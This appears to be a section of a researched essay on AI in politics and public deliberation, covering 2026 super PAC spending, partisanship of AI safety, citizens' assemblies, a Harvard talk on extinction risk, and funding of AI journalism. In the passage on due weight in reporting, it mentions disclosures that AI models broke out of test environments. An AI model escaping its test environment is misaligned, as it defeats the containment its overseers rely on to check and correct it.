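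Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry network, had a similar structure and gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some other counts are lower, at $72.3 million, perhaps because Sataua's figure comes from a tracker that also includes a super PAC supporting data centres. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* attributes a figure of $185 million to the Washington Post. That figure probably includes money that companies and investors gave to political groups but the groups had not spent on races.

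The table shows some of the closest races in Sataua's list.

| Race | Candidate | Network behind the candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future, with the data centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
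| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Moskowitz's victory contradicts Gage's count, in which the industry network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Gage may not have counted this race as competitive, since Moskowitz won by about five points.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did lose its largest bet on a competitive general election race, which was on Graham in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, an advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, and she also lost.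 But so did most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races, including Public First's own candidate in Florida.

Win rates are an even worse guide, because super PACs can raise theirs by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network. Its spokesman boasted of a success rate of roughly 92%, but Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races where they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats, and finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

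White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), counted nine losses for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races decided. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the super PACs' money, so the count is weak evidence about AI.

### Why a Democratic wave blurs the lesson

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The morning after the election, Friedman (2026) wrote in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that they had gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would win at least 258 House seats. In a year like that, a Republican could lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

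Democrats won all four of the races above in which they faced Republicans, whichever network was involved. Ricketts was the only Republican to win, and his opponent was an independent. A forecaster who knew only the candidates' parties would have predicted every winner, so these races are weak evidence about whether voters reward or punish a position on AI.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing each candidate with similar ones. In an invented example, Republicans in comparable seats do 8 points worse than in 2024, and one with support from Leading the Future does 9 points worse. At most about one point of that candidate's decline would be a sign of a backlash against the AI industry. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the networks choose whom to support and may prefer candidates already in trouble.

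Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI, which makes the results even harder to interpret. A voter who rejects a candidate after seeing an attack on an unrelated subject hasn't given an opinion on AI regulation, even if an AI company's investors paid for the attack. Gadget Review accuses both networks of disguising corporate agendas as local issues. Some advertisements did mention AI, such as Public First's first one in Tennessee, which promoted Marsha Blackburn's bills on child safety and AI.

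The ballot measures on data centres are easier to interpret, because voters were asked directly about the buildings. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. These votes show what people think of data centres near their homes, which is a different matter from what they think of superintelligence.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was within one party, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The total, about $23.1 million, matches the "more than $23 million" reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026). The Intercept's lower figure of $21.3 million appears in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

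All the candidates in the primary were Democrats, so party didn't affect the result, but the race wasn't a clean test of AI regulation either. Lasher had co-sponsored the same state AI law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and also campaigned on AI safety. He was already the favourite and had the backing of a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). The industry network defeated the candidate it had singled out, but another supporter of regulation won the seat.

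The side that spent more lost the race. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future may still have benefited if legislators elsewhere concluded that writing an AI safety law would bring millions of dollars in attacks. Fortune quotes an observer who saw such spending partly as a signal to other politicians. Public First's $15 million sent the opposite signal, that an author of such a law could expect help.

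### Democrats take up the issue

The campaign's clearest sign of a party claiming AI as its issue came from the candidates and their allies, not from the two networks. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The newer advertisements cost $60 million by some estimates.

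Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has a reason to present the strategy as a success. It argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for the message unless their own polling showed it worked. That is reasonable evidence that the message appealed to the voters those campaigns wanted, but it doesn't show how Republicans reacted.

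Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. Some warned of AI's dangers or called for a pause on data centres. The advertisements usually presented Democrats as critics of the industry and Republicans as its supporters, which gave voters a party cue. If party support harms a cause, the harm should now begin to show among Republicans.

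### Whether party support harms a popular cause

The argument against letting AI safety become partisan runs roughly as follows:

1. Strong AI laws need votes from both parties, both to pass and to survive a change of government.
2. When one party takes up a cause, many of the other party's voters and politicians turn against it.
3. A party that has turned against a cause is hard to win back.

Advocates should avoid allying with one party. Climate change is the usual cautionary example. Heninger's history of environmentalism and the 2026 essay on single-issue advocacy both reach similar conclusions.

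In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a direct reply posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, garrison (2026) argues that the second premise is false for causes as prominent and popular as regulating AI companies has become. Embracing a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. garrison gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. Partisan criticism of Joe Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser one. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read vehicle number plates, many right-wing users insulted him but agreed with him.

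The post supports funding right-wing groups that care about AI risk as well as working with Democrats. It focuses mainly on how to persuade Trump to freeze the most advanced AI development. Because he might fear the effect on the stock market, the post argues that AI has to become a much bigger political issue. It adds that many of the people with large enough audiences to make it one are partisan.

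The examples are too weak to support the argument. The first two show a president giving way on an unpopular policy, but they don't show whether his supporters changed their minds about it. The reaction to Sanders is more relevant, but people who reply to a post online are not a representative sample of Republicans, and the subject was cameras.

The Green New Deal is a counterexample, because it lost Republican support as more Republicans heard about it. A defender of the post could answer that most of them had barely heard of the plan when they first said they supported it, so their support was never firm. Whether the counterexample applies to AI then depends on how firm opinions about AI are.

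The evidence on that is mixed. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. The correlation between their two answers about data centres was 0.55, where 1 would mean everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people were evidently still making up their minds.

The direction of the change fits the post's argument. Between the two surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republican opposition grew in the same year that prominent Democrats were attacking data centres. But the second survey ended in July, before the last months of the campaign. People can also see how a data centre affects their own area, and may care about that whatever their party's position. They have no such experience of losing control of AI, so they rely more on what politicians and experts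 tell them.

Both sides could also be right about different outcomes. Pressure from Democrats might push Trump into a concession within two years and still leave Republicans less willing to keep the resulting rules. An advocate has good reason to accept that tradeoff if they expect superintelligence by 2028, but not if they expect a struggle lasting decades. The risk of AI regulation becoming a party question also varies by country. In Britain, a Labour government kept loss of control over AI within the remit of an institute that Conservatives had founded.

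An experiment could test the second premise. Researchers would show each Republican participant one of four descriptions of the same bill on safety tests, identical except that they named no sponsor, Democratic sponsors, Republican sponsors or sponsors from both parties. If the bill were clearly less popular with Democratic sponsors than with no sponsor named, that would support the warning. Researchers would need about 1,300 Republicans for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 72% to 67%. They should also repeat the experiment with a counter-argument from Trump or another Republican leader, because Republicans may accept a bill that Democrats sponsor but reject it once their own leaders attack it.

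Surveys of the same people after the midterms would show whether the effect occurs outside an experiment. If the warning is right, Republican support for AI rules should fall, starting with people who follow politics closely, as happened with climate change. If the reply is right, that support should hold steady or rise even where Democrats ran the most advertisements. As a further test, researchers can count how many Republicans in the new Congress co-sponsor AI safety bills once Democrats decide which bills come to a vote.

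## Debates and forums designed to be fair to all sides

If the parties take opposite positions on AI, voters will find it even harder to name a speaker whom both sides trust. A neutral forum does not need such a speaker if its rules are fair. Companies, universities and governments have run several such forums on AI.

### How a deliberative poll works

People often answer polls on subjects they have hardly thought about. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology can change rapidly as people learn more, and that people need time to learn, talk to each other and work out their priorities. In a deliberative poll, researchers give a cross-section of the public that time and compare their opinions before and after.

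In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and put 1,502 in a control group that would only answer surveys. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which uses data from the same forum, the assignment was random. The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 people completed the control group's surveys.

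Participants were selected less randomly than the word "random" suggests, because YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and two-thirds of those it interviewed were not interested in the forum. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum completed it, compared with 74% of the control group, so the two groups may have differed in free time or curiosity about AI. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's population by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for differences in curiosity.

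The participants received background material with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. An advisory committee vetted this material and supplied many of the experts. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had said little and intervened if anyone was rude. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts.

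Participants answered the same survey questions before and after the forum. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. Opposition among the American participants rose from 36% to 52%, and their average rating of the proposal fell by 0.97 points. But the rating also fell by nearly 0.4 points in the control group, which had not deliberated, so only about 0.6 points of the drop can be attributed to the forum.

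Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 questions in each of the four countries, or 144 times in all. They found 30 statistically significant differences, while chance alone would have produced about seven. The forum changed some opinions but had no clear effect on most questions.

Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. The control-group comparison covers only the proposals, so it is less certain that the forum caused this shift.

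### Assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland

Members of a citizens' assembly write joint recommendations instead of only answering a survey. The Belgian government held one on AI over three weekends in early 2024. The report from Belgium's EU Council presidency, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), explains that the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot. They sent half the letters to less well-off people, who volunteer less often, and aimed to give a third of the places to people aged 16 to 25. They also paid each member €320 and provided child care.

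The organisers thought that beginning with a lecture on what AI is would impose a framework on the discussion, so they instead asked members what they thought and felt about AI. Speakers from universities, business and government then responded to the members' points. However, on the first day members also saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, which could have imposed a framework too by presenting AI mainly as a set of useful tools.

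Panel members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers credited the panel with these changes but reported no control group, so they could not separate the panel's effect from that of two months of news.

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that letters to 7,000 random addresses produced 734 completed questionnaires and 177 volunteers. The organisers chose 40 members by a draw weighted towards volunteers from underrepresented groups. The weighting partly corrected the underrepresentation of people on the right, who made up 11.2% of those who answered the questionnaire, 6.8% of the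 volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly.

The choice of experts was weaker. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped to organise the assembly, gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Nothing suggests that he steered members towards this, and they also heard from two members of parliament and another outside speaker. Members gave EPFL's neutrality an average score of 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard mainly one expert can't easily tell what that expert left out.

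The Swiss members also ended up more favourable to AI. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban mention earlier research in which deliberative polling had the same effect. People may fear AI less once they understand it, or the organisers' choice of material may have reassured them. The organisers of these three forums were a company that sells AI, a government that wanted more of it and a centre that researches it. To find out whether the choice of organiser matters, researchers could ask PauseAI and an AI company to each hold a forum on the same questions, with participants from the same pool.

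### Who chooses the questions

A forum can treat every argument fairly and still leave out the subject that worries people most. The table shows how much participants in six forums could influence the agenda.

| Forum | Participants | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | 38 fixed proposals about chatbots |
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | Members chose themes within a broad question about AI in Europe |
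| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Proposals from Colorado's AI law |
| Six companies and Stanford, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | The use of AI agents |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Members chose five issues |
| Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 | The county administration's own use of AI |

Participants in Meta's forum could say whether a chatbot should flirt with its users, but none of the proposals was about whether Meta should build more powerful models. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a later poll whose agenda came from a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about people, such as in housing and health care. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was outside its scope. A legislature could reasonably want to know what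 informed people think of that law, but it would learn nothing about superintelligence from the results.

The forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, had a more loaded agenda. Its partners were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Anyone who thought companies should not release agents yet would have had to reject the premise of both questions.

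According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also served as expert panellists. Outside reviewers can correct a one-sided answer, but they can do less about a missing question unless the organisers let them change the agenda. The choice of reviewers also matters, because reviewers who all expect AI agents to be useful might find nothing wrong with either guiding question.

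Letting members choose the issues helps, but a major worry can still be left out. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The assembly made work one of its five issues but not loss of control, although its opening message called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. Members may have concluded that other problems were more urgent. They may also have heard little about loss of control, since the report's summary of the opening lecture lists AI's history, workings and resource needs, open models, and Swiss initiatives.

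Another safeguard is to have opposing sides write poll questions together. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, did this for a poll on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Its director agreed on the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute published the result as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Because Ball helped word the questions, the result is harder to dismiss than if the institute had written them alone.

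Organisers can also publish a record of the proceedings. The political theorist Hélène Landemore told Democracy Technologies that citizens' conventions lack legitimacy while they remain "black boxes", and that outsiders should be able to check which experts spoke and what they argued. The Belgian organisers published the objections members raised when they voted on each message. One member objected that making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs would mainly punish research.

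Snohomish County's council promised in advance to receive and respond to its assembly's proposals, which made it harder for the council to ignore advice it disliked. Speakers were chosen less systematically. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* quotes an organiser as saying that Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, gave a talk because she "happened to be in town".

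Even a well-run assembly suits some questions better than others. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies should decide what society values and how much risk it should accept, while specialists should diagnose technical incidents. An assembly could not easily determine whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, but it could discuss which of those figures would justify delaying a new model. Its answer would have a better claim to represent the public than the personal threshold of an expert like Ana or Ben. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent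 one for the UK.

### The Harvard discussion of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people went to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in the book that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

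*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The typical respondent chose the range from 40% to 60% before the event and 60% to 80% afterwards. The paper's table groups respondents by how much they had previously heard or read about the subject, and leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

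| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, and only the self-described experts' average fell. But there were ten experts, so 20% of them is two people, and their result could easily be due to chance. Newcomers may also have shifted more because they had fewer settled opinions.

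The event had no control group. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half the audience is missing from the results. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the surveys were anonymous. Soares was also judging the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin disclose his role and most of these limitations, so readers can take them into account.

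The respondents, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. The same rise would be just as likely if a persuasive speaker had won over people who did not know the best replies. Kestin raised objections, but a moderator who has to draw out the guest's arguments is a poor substitute for an opponent with a prepared case and equal time.

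Worry fell at the Belgian panel and rose at the Harvard event, but neither had a control group. Anyone who dismisses the Harvard result for this reason has the same reason to doubt the Belgian one as evidence that informed people stop worrying. Even a well-measured change of opinion does not show whether people moved closer to the truth or only closer to the views of the speakers they heard.

### Equal time and due weight

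Most people will never attend an assembly. They learn about AI from the news. The simplest rule for journalists is to give each side equal time. American broadcasters must follow a version of this rule for election candidates. A station that gives one candidate airtime must generally offer rivals the same opportunity, though news programmes are exempt. The rule suits elections because voters, not broadcasters, should decide which candidate is better.

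Giving both sides equal time on a question of fact can mislead people, a problem known as false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Most climate scientists by then accepted that humans contributed, so the coverage would have made scientists seem more divided than they were.

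Wikipedia deals with the problem by requiring "due weight", which means editors have to represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view that only a tiny minority holds usually gets no space except in an article about that view. Popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. An article about climate change can therefore state that humans cause warming without giving half its length to people who deny it.

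This rule is much harder to apply to the danger of extinction from AI, because experts disagree widely about it. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question much like theirs. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. Five imaginary experts who put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 13% and 60% would produce the same median and mean. If an editor interviewed only the most sceptical and the most pessimistic of them, readers would not hear from the other three, and if the editor printed only the median, readers would not learn that one expert put the risk at 60%.

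The five experts do not form two sides either. The one who says 5% may agree with the one who says 13% about nearly everything, including which laws to pass. Editors also have to decide whose opinions to count. In Field's survey, the experts who knew the arguments about extinction least well were also the least concerned, so including or excluding them could change the "expert view" considerably.

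Journalists can still give some claims more weight than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke out of test environments, so a reporter does not need to find someone who denies it. When covering whether such incidents make extinction likely, the reporter should describe the range of opinion and the reasons for it. The same approach applies to an accelerationist's claims about medical benefits. There is good evidence that AI has helped doctors detect cancer, but any figure for the number of deaths a slowdown would cause is a guess.

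### Donors who pay for AI reporting

Rules for writing a fair story do not cover who pays the reporter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI in newsrooms for several months. It has supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. In late 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written one of the network's stories about OpenAI. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes the main objection, that some of Tarbell's money came from the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned.

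In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell replied that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why the funding mattered. OpenAI declined to comment. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave between $100,000 and $1 million and often supports effective altruist projects. The Examiner accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as the host newsroom's other work, but objects that the money amplifies their coverage.

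The firewall and the fact-checking address the charge that donors dictate or distort stories, but not the objection about amplification. A newsroom with a free reporter covering AI will probably publish more about AI and less about subjects that no donor pays for. This is issue selection, even if no donor ever calls an editor. Readers could judge it better if newsrooms named the fellowship in each story and disclosed when one of the fellowship's funders appeared in the text.

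AI companies pay for journalism too. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to fund four local newsrooms for the news company Axios, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had earlier criticised the "welfare-state mentality" of companies that beg OpenAI and Google for money. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a further $5 million and $3 million in technology credits from OpenAI for the American Journalism Project. An OpenAI executive described the company's local news deals as part of its mission and said they show that the technology can benefit society.

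OpenAI's grants support local news in general, while Tarbell's fellows write specifically about AI, so Tarbell's donors have a more direct effect on how much AI coverage appears. But a newsroom that depends on OpenAI may hesitate to investigate it, and readers would not know which stories it had avoided. Researchers could compare fellows with staff reporters at the same outlets, and newsrooms before and after they took OpenAI's money. For each group, they could record which risks and benefits it covered, whom it quoted and how often it published corrections.

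### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to public meetings, polls and news articles as well as assemblies. A bad answer to one of them is a reason to trust the result less, but seldom a reason to ignore it.

1. Who paid, and what result would they like? Ask this of safety donors and AI companies alike.
2. How did the participants get there? People who buy a ticket to a book talk differ from people who answer a letter, and both differ from people who throw the letter away.
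3. Who chose the questions, and could participants add one or reject one?
4. Did people from opposing sides approve the briefing and the wording before anyone else saw them?
5. Did experts who disagree answer the same questions, with equal time to prepare?
6. If opinions changed, did they change more than in a similar group that did not take part?
7. Can outsiders read the briefing, the list of speakers and the objections of members who disagreed?
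8. For each factual claim, does the space given to doubters match their support among people who have studied that claim?
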